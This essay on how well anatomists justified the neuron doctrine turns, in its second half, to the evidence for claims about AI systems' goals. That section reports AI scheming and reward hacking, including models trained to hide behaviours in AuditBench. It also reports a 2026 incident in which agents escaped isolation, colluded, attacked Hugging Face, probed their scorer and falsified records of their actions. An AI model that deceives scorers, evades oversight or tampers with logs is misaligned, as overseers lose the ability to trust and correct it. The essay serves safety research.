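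How well evidence supports a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. In the invented example of a stain that stops where two cells fuse, one free ending raised the probability of separation only from 50% to 54%. Palay and Palade's 1955 picture made separation almost certain, but it did not change how strongly that one ending supported it. An anatomist who was 99% sure from that ending alone would have been overconfident, even though the cells were separate.

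John Eccles, a pupil of Sherrington, is a real example from the same field. As Thomson recounts, Eccles applied acetylcholine to a frog's spinal cord and found no sign that it carried signals between nerve cells. He took this as evidence against any chemical transmission in the spinal cord, and he argued for nearly two decades that signals cross synapses electrically. Electrical synapses were later found throughout the mammalian brain, but that doesn't strengthen the evidence from his experiment, which had tested only one of many chemicals.

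Defenders of Cajal can reply that if the conclusions people draw from a stain keep turning out to be right, the stain was probably a better guide than anyone could prove at the time. This is fair, and the spines and growth cones count in Cajal's favour. But the question of whether neurons were separate had only two broad answers, so being right about it once is weak evidence that the method was reliable.

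Like the horizontal cells of the retina, basket cells and their neighbours, the stellate cells, look separate on a Golgi slide but are connected. In 1972 Sotelo and Llinás found gap junctions between basket and stellate cells.

If later confirmation were enough to show that a belief had been well supported, the same would apply to the reticularists' beliefs. Held and Auerbach drew a dense covering of endings, and electron microscopy confirmed it almost sixty years later. The neuronists who called this covering an artefact had no independent evidence that it was. Their stain showed fewer endings, but until 1961 nobody knew which endings it left out.

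## What counts as adequate justification for accepting a theory?

Historians who disagree about whether anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine too early often ask different questions. Breidbach asked whether anatomy could have settled the dispute before the 1950s. De Carlos and Borrell compared Cajal's preparations with Golgi's. Guillery asked what the doctrine was useful for.

Philosophers of science distinguish several attitudes toward a theory, which require different amounts of evidence. In December 1891, when Waldeyer finished his review, an anatomist could believe claim 2 (nerve cells meet by contact and do not fuse), accept it as a basis for work, judge it worth pursuing, or judge it better than its rivals.

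### Believing that nerve cells are separate

Scientific realists hold that accepting a theory means believing it is true. How much evidence this requires depends on exactly what someone believes and how confidently. In 1891, an anatomist had good grounds for thinking that vertebrate nerve cells were probably separate. The pattern of free endings counted heavily against Golgi's network, and the damage in Forel's experiments stayed within the injured cells. But certainty was not justified, because the black reaction might always have stopped where two cells joined.

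Cajal's claim that nerve cells never fuse needed even more evidence. Suppose there are 20 kinds of junction in the nervous system, and an anatomist is 97% sure of each one that the cells there are separate. If the 20 judgements are independent, he should be only 54% sure that none of the junctions is fused (0.97^20). The true figure would be higher, because cells that are separate in the cerebellum are probably separate in the retina too. But a claim about every junction is still riskier than a claim about a typical one. By 1891 Cajal had examined only some regions, mostly in young animals.

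### Accepting the claim as a basis for work

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a scientist can accept a theory without believing all of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, acceptance in his view has two parts. The scientist believes that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. He also commits to a research programme and bets that he can account for new findings without giving up the theory. He can then explain things in the theory's terms, as if he fully believed it, while staying agnostic about its unobservable parts.

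Applied strictly, van Fraassen's view makes the whole nerve cell unobservable. He holds that people observe only what they can perceive unaided, so someone at a microscope sees an image, not a cell. That would remove the distinction that matters here, between seeing where a branch stops and inferring a gap beyond it. A looser version, which isn't van Fraassen's own, counts anything a light microscope can resolve as observable. An anatomist who accepted claim 2 in this sense would expect every slide and experiment to come out as if nerve cells were separate, but would leave open what happens at the junction.

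This was a reasonable position in 1891, although it went beyond the evidence. Empirical adequacy covers every observable fact, including those nobody has looked at yet. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that a scientist's present evidence cannot show that a theory fits all the facts rather than just those observed so far. Apparent counterevidence came within a few years, when Apáthy described fibrils that seemed to run from cell to cell in worms. Neuronists kept the theory and looked for faults in the new preparations, as van Fraassen would expect of people committed to a research programme.

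Van Fraassen meant this as an account of what science aims at, and he allowed individual scientists to believe more. He would have denied that Cajal needed to believe that nerve cells are separate to do his work, but he could not have called Cajal irrational for believing it.

### Did supporters hold the doctrine as a tool?

Guillery gave the best argument for accepting the doctrine without fully believing it when he recommended keeping it as a practical tool for working out the brain's long pathways. To trace a pathway, an anatomist can injure a group of nerve cells or cut their fibres and then look for what degenerates. The anatomist has to assume that each fibre belongs to one cell body (claim 1) and dies without it (claim 4), but very little about how the far end of the fibre meets the next cell.

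Much of the later work was of this kind. According to *Neuroanatomy*, anatomists after Cajal concentrated on long tracts and used techniques that were in place before he began, such as those of Nissl and Marchi. Marchi's method stains the fatty sheaths of dying fibres, so it shows where a damaged tract runs but not what its endings look like. Someone who worked this way could stay agnostic about claim 2 with almost no effect on their work.

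Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, takes a similar view of research today. She defines the doctrine more ambitiously, to include the idea that understanding the activity of neurons is enough to understand the brain. She notes that brains also use activity averaged over groups of neurons, and that genes and glial cells affect how neurons respond, but she thinks an approximation of the doctrine still usefully guides research.

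However, this was Guillery's own verdict in 2007, and few of the original supporters seem to have held the doctrine in this way. Sherrington came closest, since he built his account of reflexes around a surface between neurons whose existence he considered only likely. Later writers tend to leave out this caution. *Brain Structure and Function* reports that Sherrington accepted Cajal's proposal, "as he clearly stated", but the passage it quotes in support begins with "if".

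Cajal was not agnostic in this sense. In a passage of his Nobel lecture that Thomson reproduces, he called the doctrine an "inevitable postulate" and said it followed from "the whole of these facts", so he was not adopting it merely for convenience. He added that some of the physiological inferences could not be considered "unimpeachable dogmas". He was therefore more willing to treat the doctrine's claims about function as open than its claims about anatomy, though elsewhere in the lecture he allowed that there might be links nobody had yet seen.

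Most other supporters left no record of how firmly they believed the doctrine. There is indirect evidence in the panic that, by Cajal's account, spread among them when the chain theory gained ground around 1900. People who were only using the doctrine as a tool would have had less reason to panic, though still some, because the chain theory also threatened claim 4, on which tracing depends. Most supporters therefore probably believed the doctrine. They could have used Guillery's argument to justify relying on it, but they gave a different justification.

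Scientists can also be too committed to a theory, whether or not they believe it. David Parker, a physiologist at Cambridge, gives an example in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*. Once neuroscientists had accepted the neuron doctrine, they also assumed that the adult mammalian brain gains no new neurons, a view Cajal had supported. In the 1960s Joseph Altman gave adult rats and cats a radioactive chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA, and he found new neurons. Michael Kaplan supported the result with electron microscopy in the 1970s. Both men met resistance and moved to other work, and most neuroscientists didn't accept the finding until after more studies in the 1990s. Parker doesn't think the commitment was simply a mistake, because it had also let other scientists do valuable research.

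John Eccles is a better model for how to treat a theory one is committed to. Parker describes how Eccles, who believed that signals cross between nerve cells electrically, followed the advice of his friend the philosopher Karl Popper to state his hypothesis precisely enough to be proved wrong. It predicted that certain cells in a cat's spinal cord would show excitation followed by inhibition. He and his colleagues recorded only inhibition, and he gave the hypothesis up. No neuronist in 1891 could have tested claim 2 in a comparable way, because no instrument at the time could have shown a fine join if there was one.

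### Judging the claim worth pursuing

Scientists can be justified in working on a theory long before they are justified in believing it. *Rationally warranted promise* credits Larry Laudan as one of the first philosophers of science to draw attention to this difference. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition, a broad programme that produces a series of theories, if its theories are improving at solving problems faster than those of any rival. Von Eckardt (1990) states and then criticises this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*.

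Neuronists met this standard easily in 1891. In three years they had described where axon branches end in the cerebellum and how sensory fibres reach the motor cells of the spinal cord. Golgi had essentially finished his work on the subject by 1883. His network theory offered a general explanation of how distant parts of the brain could act together, but it had not led to a comparable series of discoveries.

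But around 1900, Laudan's rule could have favoured the other side. Stains for neurofibrils were producing many new findings, and most publications on nerve regeneration followed the chain theory. A young scientist like Bethe could rationally have pursued both, and both turned out to be wrong. So claim 2 being worth pursuing in 1891 does not show that anatomists were entitled to teach it as established. The rule is also little help with a new idea, such as Forel's denial of the network in January 1887, which had no record of progress to measure.

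### Judging the claim better than its rivals

In 1891 the neuron doctrine had two rivals, Gerlach's net of dendrites and Golgi's network of axons. Golgi had refuted the first, and Cajal's slides were strong evidence against the second. By elimination, the best available account was that nerve cells touch without fusing.

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this kind of reasoning is often unsafe. Ruling out every theory but one is reliable only if the scientist has thought of all the plausible ones. Stanford found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well, including some that later scientists accepted. He concluded that many of today's fundamental theories probably also have equally well-supported alternatives that no one has thought of. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty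 2007) describes the problem as a combination of two older arguments against realism. One is that the same data can fit several theories, and the other is that many successful past theories have proved false.

The objection applies to claim 2 even though two cells are either fused or not, which leaves no third possibility to overlook. Anatomists had ruled out only the networks that Gerlach and Golgi described, not every form of fusion. Before the end of the decade, Apáthy and Held had described new ways in which nerve cells might be continuous, and Held's kind of fusion could have looked the same as contact on a slide.

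An anatomist could have allowed for this by reserving some probability for theories nobody had proposed. Suppose he gave contact a probability of 45%, the networks already described 45%, and undescribed kinds of fusion 10%. Suppose also that the chance of seeing a free ending was 95% if the cells only touched, 10% if they formed one of the known networks, and 80% if they were fused in an undescribed way, because the stain might not cross the fusion. After seeing one free ending, he should be about 77% sure of contact, and most of his remaining doubt should be about undescribed fusion. If he had left out undescribed fusion and started with 50% each for contact and the known networks, he would have reached about 90%.

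Gap junctions are an even better example of an alternative nobody had conceived, because neither side in 1891 had imagined cells that were connected but not fused. Cajal later argued, in a passage Parker quotes, that damage could not cause such sharply confined degeneration unless neurons were wholly independent. But Sotelo's frog endings died despite their gap junctions, so Cajal had overlooked a possibility. He could say only that no connection he knew of would account for the facts.

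*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* replies to Stanford that science might work less well if scientists felt they had to treat their theories as mere instruments, partly because it is unclear which theories his problem of unconceived alternatives covers. The neuron doctrine suggests that the problem can cover one part of a theory and not another. Anatomists could list the ways they might be wrong about the course of an axon as far as its last visible twig (part of claim 1), and check most of them on other slides. They could not do this for the junction, so they had reason to be less sure of claim 2 than of claim 1, even though both were part of the neuron doctrine.

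| Standard | What it asks | Claim 2 in December 1891 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Is it true? | Justified as likely in vertebrates, but not as certain or without exception |
| Acceptance for work | Will slides and experiments come out as if it were true? | Justified as a bet |
| Pursuit | Is it solving problems faster than its rivals? | Clearly justified |
| Comparison | Is it better than the rivals on offer? | Justified against Gerlach and Golgi, but not against fusions nobody had yet described |

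### Judging past scientists by the outcome

None of these verdicts depends on what electron microscopists found in the 1950s. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield attacked judging the past by how things turned out. He criticised historians who told English history as progress towards the liberties of their own day, and who sorted people into those who helped it and those who hindered it. Historians of science now use "Whig history" for accounts that sort scientists the same way. The article *Wilhelm von Waldeyer* does this when it measures Golgi's theory against "the truth". Parker notes that the historian Thomas Kuhn found the same fault in most textbooks, which revise the past to look like a logical progression towards present knowledge.

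The trouble with such accounts is that people can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Parker describes how the French mathematician Laplace tried to explain why the measured speed of sound differed from the predicted one. Laplace combined a false theory of heat with faulty measurements, and the two errors cancelled out, giving a nearly correct figure. A historian who looked only at that figure would praise both the theory and the measurements.

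Historians can still use later knowledge to judge how strong the old evidence was. For example, we now know that the synaptic gap is too narrow for Cajal to have seen. Historians can test a verdict on how well anatomists reasoned in 1891 by asking whether it would change if Palay had found fused membranes in 1955. It shouldn't, because the anatomists' evidence would have been the same.

Some of Golgi's defenders make the opposite mistake and credit him because part of his view resembles later findings, as Fields did with gap junctions. This mistake is most tempting with Golgi's view that nerve cells act together. Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, writes that newer methods, which record from many neurons at once, have shown that groups of neurons can form physiological units. Golgi had no such recordings. He deserves credit for doubting claim 5 (the nerve cell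 is a unit of function) in 1906, when he had good reasons to, but those reasons were not evidence for what Yuste describes.

### Did a tool drive the change?

Acceptance is easier to call premature if anatomists abandoned a working framework for the doctrine. Another view is that they had no agreed framework to abandon and that a new tool drove the change. Parker makes the first point but rejects the second, which comes from a different author.

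Kuhn used "paradigm" for the ideas and practices that a scientific field shares. In his account of scientific revolutions, findings that don't fit the paradigm accumulate until the field reaches a crisis and replaces the paradigm with an incompatible one. Parker argues that the neuron doctrine did not arise this way, because the field was previously in a "pre-paradigm state", with no dominant idea to overthrow.

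García-Lorenzo and colleagues instead call the reticular theory the prevailing theory of the time, and Bock writes that Gerlach's authority supported it for twenty years. The theory may have prevailed in the sense that many anatomists believed in some kind of network, but it fell well short of a paradigm, because Gerlach and Golgi disagreed about what the network was made of and Kölliker had held the theory only as a hypothesis.

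In *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, Bickle (2016) argues that the field's revolutions over the past 60 years came entirely from new experimental tools, such as fine electrodes that record from single cells and methods for switching off chosen genes in mice. His claim doesn't cover the 1890s. Yuste comes closer to that period when he writes that neuroscience's focus on the single neuron reflects its origins at a time when methods for studying single neurons were prominent.

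Parker objects that both sides used Golgi's stain, so it cannot have triggered the doctrine. He gives more weight to Cajal's decision to study simpler and younger tissue, and to Sherrington's insight that separate neurons would make reflexes easier to explain. The dates support him, since the stain was fourteen years old when Cajal first saw it. But this shows only that the stain was not enough by itself. It was still necessary for the doctrine's success, because without it nobody could have followed axons to their last branches, and Cajal's choice of young tissue worked because it made the stain work better. The stain probably also shaped what people concluded, because a method that shows one cell at a time makes it natural to think of the single cell as the unit of function.

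If Parker is right about the state of the field, anatomists gave up little by adopting the doctrine as a basis for work. Otherwise, they would have had to work without any shared account while waiting about sixty years for an instrument that could show the junction. In that sense acceptance in the 1890s was not premature, but whether anatomists should have believed the doctrine is a separate question. Researchers have fewer chances to discover that they are wrong in a field with few well-developed rival theories and one dominant stain, so anatomists in 1891 had more reason than usual not to be certain of claim 2.

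## What follows for claims to have read an AI system's goals?

Anatomists in 1891 had to decide how firmly to believe in a boundary between nerve cells that they could not see with any instrument. Researchers who want to know an AI system's goals face a similar decision. These systems are artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units, and their behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so developers do not write a network's goals into it and may not know what they are. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and some also hope to find its goals there.

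### Cells and chimpanzees

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares AI interpretability with early cell theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a separate thing and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was in the paper's words "horribly wrong".

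Olah and colleagues made three bold claims that they called speculative but thought worth stating. The first is that features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something meaningful, are the basic units of a neural network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a step of its work. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

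Their best evidence concerned units in an image-recognition network that respond to curves. When they generated images to make such a unit respond as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, the unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next angle began to respond. They could also work out a method for detecting curves from the weights, and a replacement whose weights they set by hand to follow that method behaved much like the original. These arguments use quite different methods, so a single fault is unlikely to affect them all, whereas one could affect every slide made with the black reaction.

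But a curve detector is not a goal, and Olah and colleagues admitted that reliable statements about a whole network's behaviour are very hard to make. "This model has goal G" is such a statement. Their work was also on networks that label pictures, while recent claims about goals mostly concern language models, which produce text and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer.

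In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want the AI system to have. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But researchers picked out impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

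Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in research on scheming. In one well-known story, the language model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because the model could not browse. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad moves. Other researchers told a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps going, it is doing the same thing as a model that wavers between two conflicting instructions on a harmless subject such as desserts, though it sounds more alarming.

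They did not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, only that the evidence could not support strong claims either way.

Systematic counting exposed the ape researchers' mistake, but no amount of counting could have told Cajal whether the black reaction stops where two cells fuse. Claims about an AI system's goals can go wrong in both ways. Summerfield and colleagues recommend better controls and clearer theories, which would deal with the ape researchers' kind of mistake. But careful experiments might still leave more than one goal that fits the results, a problem they do not discuss.

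### How researchers infer a goal

An observer can infer a goal from behaviour by asking which goal would make the actions sensible. Inverse reinforcement learning does this computationally, by searching for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which the recorded actions would score well. Many reward functions fit any given record. For example, doubling every score leaves the best action unchanged.

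That example is harmless, but others are not. An agent might learn to leave rooms whose exit is always a green door in the north wall. The goals "go to the green door" and "go north" predict the same steps, so a thousand successful runs would not change their relative odds. One run in a room with the green door in the south wall would distinguish them, but only an observer who had thought of both goals would know to try it.

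Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals. They note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer designs the environments and the agent sees everything, pursues its goal perfectly and generalizes perfectly, but they think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent may also fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or behave well because good behaviour happens to serve a bad goal.

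Arghal and colleagues' own experiment shows how a rival goal can stay hidden. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This fits "reach the goal square", but it also fits "pick up keys, then reach the goal square". They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. So neither description is right, because the agent often ignored the useless key, but the key clearly affected where it went.

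A second source of evidence is what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often treat this "chain of thought" as a record of how the model reached its answer. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this is contested. They describe a study in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the reasoning mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. (Later in the article, they instead give 20–30% as the share of cases in which the models failed to mention it.) A chain of thought can therefore leave out something that affected the answer.

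*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem with written evidence. It notes that a person can work out what a dog believes about unattended food because the dog's drives are familiar, whereas a language model's beliefs and drives are both uncertain. In ordinary conversation the model only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, no separate action shows which statement to take as its belief.

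The third source is the model's internal activity. Researchers train a probe, a small program, to predict some fact from that activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the maze, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal square. The model's activity held more of this map before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. But a probe can find information that the model does not use. The positions were also in the text the model had just received, so the map may only be a record of its input.

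### Four claims in one

Summerfield and colleagues split scheming into separate claims, such as that a system has goals people do not want and that it hides them. "This model has goal G" can be split up in the same way. The following list is modelled on the six claims of the neuron doctrine and not taken from the interpretability literature:

- Representation: something inside the model stands for G, or for the outcome that G aims at.
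- Control: that representation drives the model's behaviour.
- No equal rival: no other goal explains the evidence as well.
- Generality: the goal still guides the model in situations unlike those in which anyone has tested it.

As with the doctrine, evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the rest. The maze probes support the claim about representation. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the map, which is some evidence that the map controls them, but a map could match the moves without causing them. To establish control, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which found a representation of the board that affects the model's output. That is good evidence of control, but the representation is of the state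 of a game, not a goal.

The agent's performance also held up when the researchers rotated or reflected the mazes. This supports generality, but only across a small change in situation.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether complete access to a network leaves only one possible explanation of how it works, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two inner layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The question was which method the network used, and where.

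They first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly by itself. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read the units as logical steps, such as AND and OR, so that every unit's activity fitted the activity of the units feeding into it. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

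They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods and looking for places in the network where the steps of each could be happening. To test each candidate, they replaced part of the network's activity with what it would have been for a different input, then checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were using that method. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

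The problem got worse in larger networks. As the inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that a network with more to compute has fewer alternative explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

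These are still toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who claims it doesn't should explain why. They also count two explanations as incompatible when both describe the same method in different parts of the network, so their totals make disagreement about the method itself look greater than it is.

In the 1890s, the obstacle was the resolution of the microscope. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, could read every weight and intervene on every unit, yet many explanations still passed their tests. The claim that no rival explanation fits as well can therefore be wrong for reasons that finer observation would not fix.

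They suggest that this may not matter if a researcher only wants an explanation that helps predict and control the network. That is reasonable for XOR, where every valid explanation gives the same output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. It is less reassuring for goals, which they did not study. People want to know a model's goal mainly to predict what it will do in untested situations, where two goals that fit every test so far may lead to different behavior.

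### Searching for something that researchers planted

Researchers can check their methods on a model in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue an objective that exploited the way it was scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. That is encouraging, but the experiment used a single model, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer.

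Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that result in *AuditBench*, for which they built a larger, repeatable test. They trained a language model to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They trained in each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to reveal it when asked. These combinations produced 56 models.

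The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

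Tools that look inside the model did less well. They raised average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against disclosure. In one case, an internal tool broke the target model's activity into features that people can label, some of which concerned AI regulation. With this lead, the investigator found the model's hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. However, two tools that only varied the prompts raised the figure to 15 of 16.

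Often the evidence was there, but the investigator did not recognize what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The internal tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never considered that the model might be cheating.

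Another tool pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but the model then often produced confessions to faults it did not have. The investigator followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22% of runs, well below the rate with chat alone. So a confession that appears after a researcher has altered the model may be an artefact of the method.

AuditBench gives interpretability a kind of control that anatomists lacked for the black reaction. Sheshadri and colleagues know which behaviours they planted, so they can count how often each tool finds them. It is less clear whether the results hold for behaviours that nobody planted, since the researchers warn that those from narrow training may be easier to find. Many of the 14 planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals. For example, a model can get steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation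 without pursuing a goal.

The success rates are especially important when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful hidden behaviour, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker training against disclosure, the best tool succeeded in about 87% of runs. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, the chance of a hidden behaviour would fall to about 3%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 16%. Auditors therefore need to know which kind of model they are testing to decide which figure applies.

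The invented example makes the auditor's task easier than it would be in practice, because a real investigator with ten guesses also has to work out which one is right. The claim that a model has no hidden goal is as sweeping as Cajal's statement that nerve cells never fuse, and it needs more evidence than the claim that a model has one particular goal.

### What seemed to motivate the Hugging Face attack

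In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

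The case for this reading is fairly strong. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, so they did not need to steal them. But in their messages and reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and would reject one from an illegitimate source. They lacked a way to get past that check. Stolen solutions would also have been little use to the many agents that had already concluded their tasks had no solution.

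OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would have found the attack pointless or attributed it to some other goal. Inferring the agents' goal therefore depends on inferring what they believed. METR could infer their beliefs because it had their private reasoning as well as a record of their actions.

The agents' chains of thought are better evidence than they might have been, because the agents that researched ways to falsify the record of their actions did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning too. METR is not sure why.

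METR also describes several weaknesses in its evidence. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing. About 7% of the records contained falsified actions. Those the investigators noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. They could not run the main model involved, so they could not try variations on it. The AI agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in OpenAI's test. METR does not make this point, but a model analyzing the same kind of model might share its blind spots, much as two anatomists using the same stain would.

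A reader commenting on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is largely compatible with METR's account, since learning about the scorer could help an agent get a passing score. The two explanations would differ over agents that gave up their own chances to help others, and METR found some. These agents ran risky experiments that crashed or ended their own runs but produced information for the group. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". But some of those that ran the experiments had little left to lose, because they had reasoned that their own runs were already spoiled. Their behaviour is harder to explain on the simpler reading, but does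 not rule it out.

The case avoids some of Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, the scenario was not fiction designed to tempt them, and the evidence is much more than an anecdote. But the evidence does not show that these models have a lasting goal of deceiving scorers. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances.

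The table shows how far each study supports the four claims. A dash means that the study had little bearing on the claim.

| Evidence | Representation | Control | No equal rival | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent (Arghal and colleagues) | Good for the map and the goal square | Weak: the moves fit the map | One rival tested, with a mixed result | Some, for rotated and reflected mazes |
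| XOR networks (Méloux and colleagues) | Many candidates | Many candidates pass the tests | Fails, for methods of computing | — |
| Planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | — | Good for the behaviour, unclear for any goal behind it | The right answer is often missing even from ten guesses | Unknown for behaviours that nobody planted |
| Hugging Face agents (METR) | — | Some, from actions and written reasoning | Good against stealing answers, weak against simple persistence | Outside the investigation |

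### Better access, a vaguer target

In some ways researchers are much better placed than the anatomists were. They can read every weight of a model exactly, and they can rerun the model on the same input with one small change, whereas an anatomist needed fresh tissue for each attempt. Olah and colleagues use such changes to test understanding, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they also know the right answer in advance.

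These advantages depend on access to the model. Outsiders usually cannot read the weights of the most capable commercial models, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI said the main model was not available even to its own researchers.

An AI system's goals, however, are a less definite target than the boundary between two nerve cells. A membrane either separates the cells or it does not, and this was as true in 1891 as in 1955. There may be no such fact about a goal. In a footnote, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes this point about beliefs: many similar attributions might lead to identical predictions, and there may be no "ground truth" about which one a system really has. "Go to the green door" might describe a definite structure inside the agent, or it might be a convenient summary of what the agent does.

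If an AI system's goal is only a summary of its behavior, no instrument could settle what the goal is in the way that electron microscopy settled whether nerve cells are separate. Researchers could still, in principle, compare two descriptions of the goal by setting up a situation where they disagree and observing what the system does. Two descriptions that agree about every possible situation don't differ in any way that matters for safety. But the possible situations are endless, so such tests can support the claim that a description holds in all of them without ever proving it.

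Even if an AI system's goals are definite structures, no tool now in use seems able to settle what they are. Tools that read a model's internal activity are the nearest equivalent to a better microscope, but in AuditBench they did worse than carefully varied prompts. The tools' results also depended heavily on how the target model had been trained.

Unlike nervous tissue, AI systems can also hide what investigators are looking for. The models in AuditBench had been trained to do so, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with records that investigators later read. A model may therefore appear innocent because of its training, whereas a nerve ending could not appear free for that reason. Developers also replace their models often, so a finding about one may not apply to the next, while Cajal could expect birds' cerebellums to stay the same from year to year.

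### The danger of too much doubt

The history of the neuron doctrine is also a reason to avoid complete scepticism. By ruling out networks one at a time, anatomists reached a largely correct conclusion about vertebrates, that nerve cells touch without fusing, long before they had decisive evidence.

Researchers can study an AI system's goals in the same way. METR showed that stealing answers was an unlikely explanation without knowing all of the agents' goals. A probe, a record of behaviour and a chain of thought can each mislead, but in different ways, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than many more results from any one of them.

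Sceptics also need evidence for their explanations. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose character may do terrible things that don't reflect what the actor wants. This is a serious alternative and will sometimes be right. But a sceptic's explanation can also be wrong, as it was when neuronists dismissed the axon endings that Held and Auerbach drew. Someone who dismisses a model's written plan as role play should be able to say what the model would do differently if it were not playing a role, and then test that prediction.

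Developers can also act on a claim they do not fully believe. If there is moderate evidence that a model will try to deceive its scorer, they can limit its access to other computers while they investigate, and they lose relatively little if the suspicion is wrong. Removing those limits because nobody has found a harmful goal is harder to justify, because it relies on the generality claim, for which there is the least evidence.
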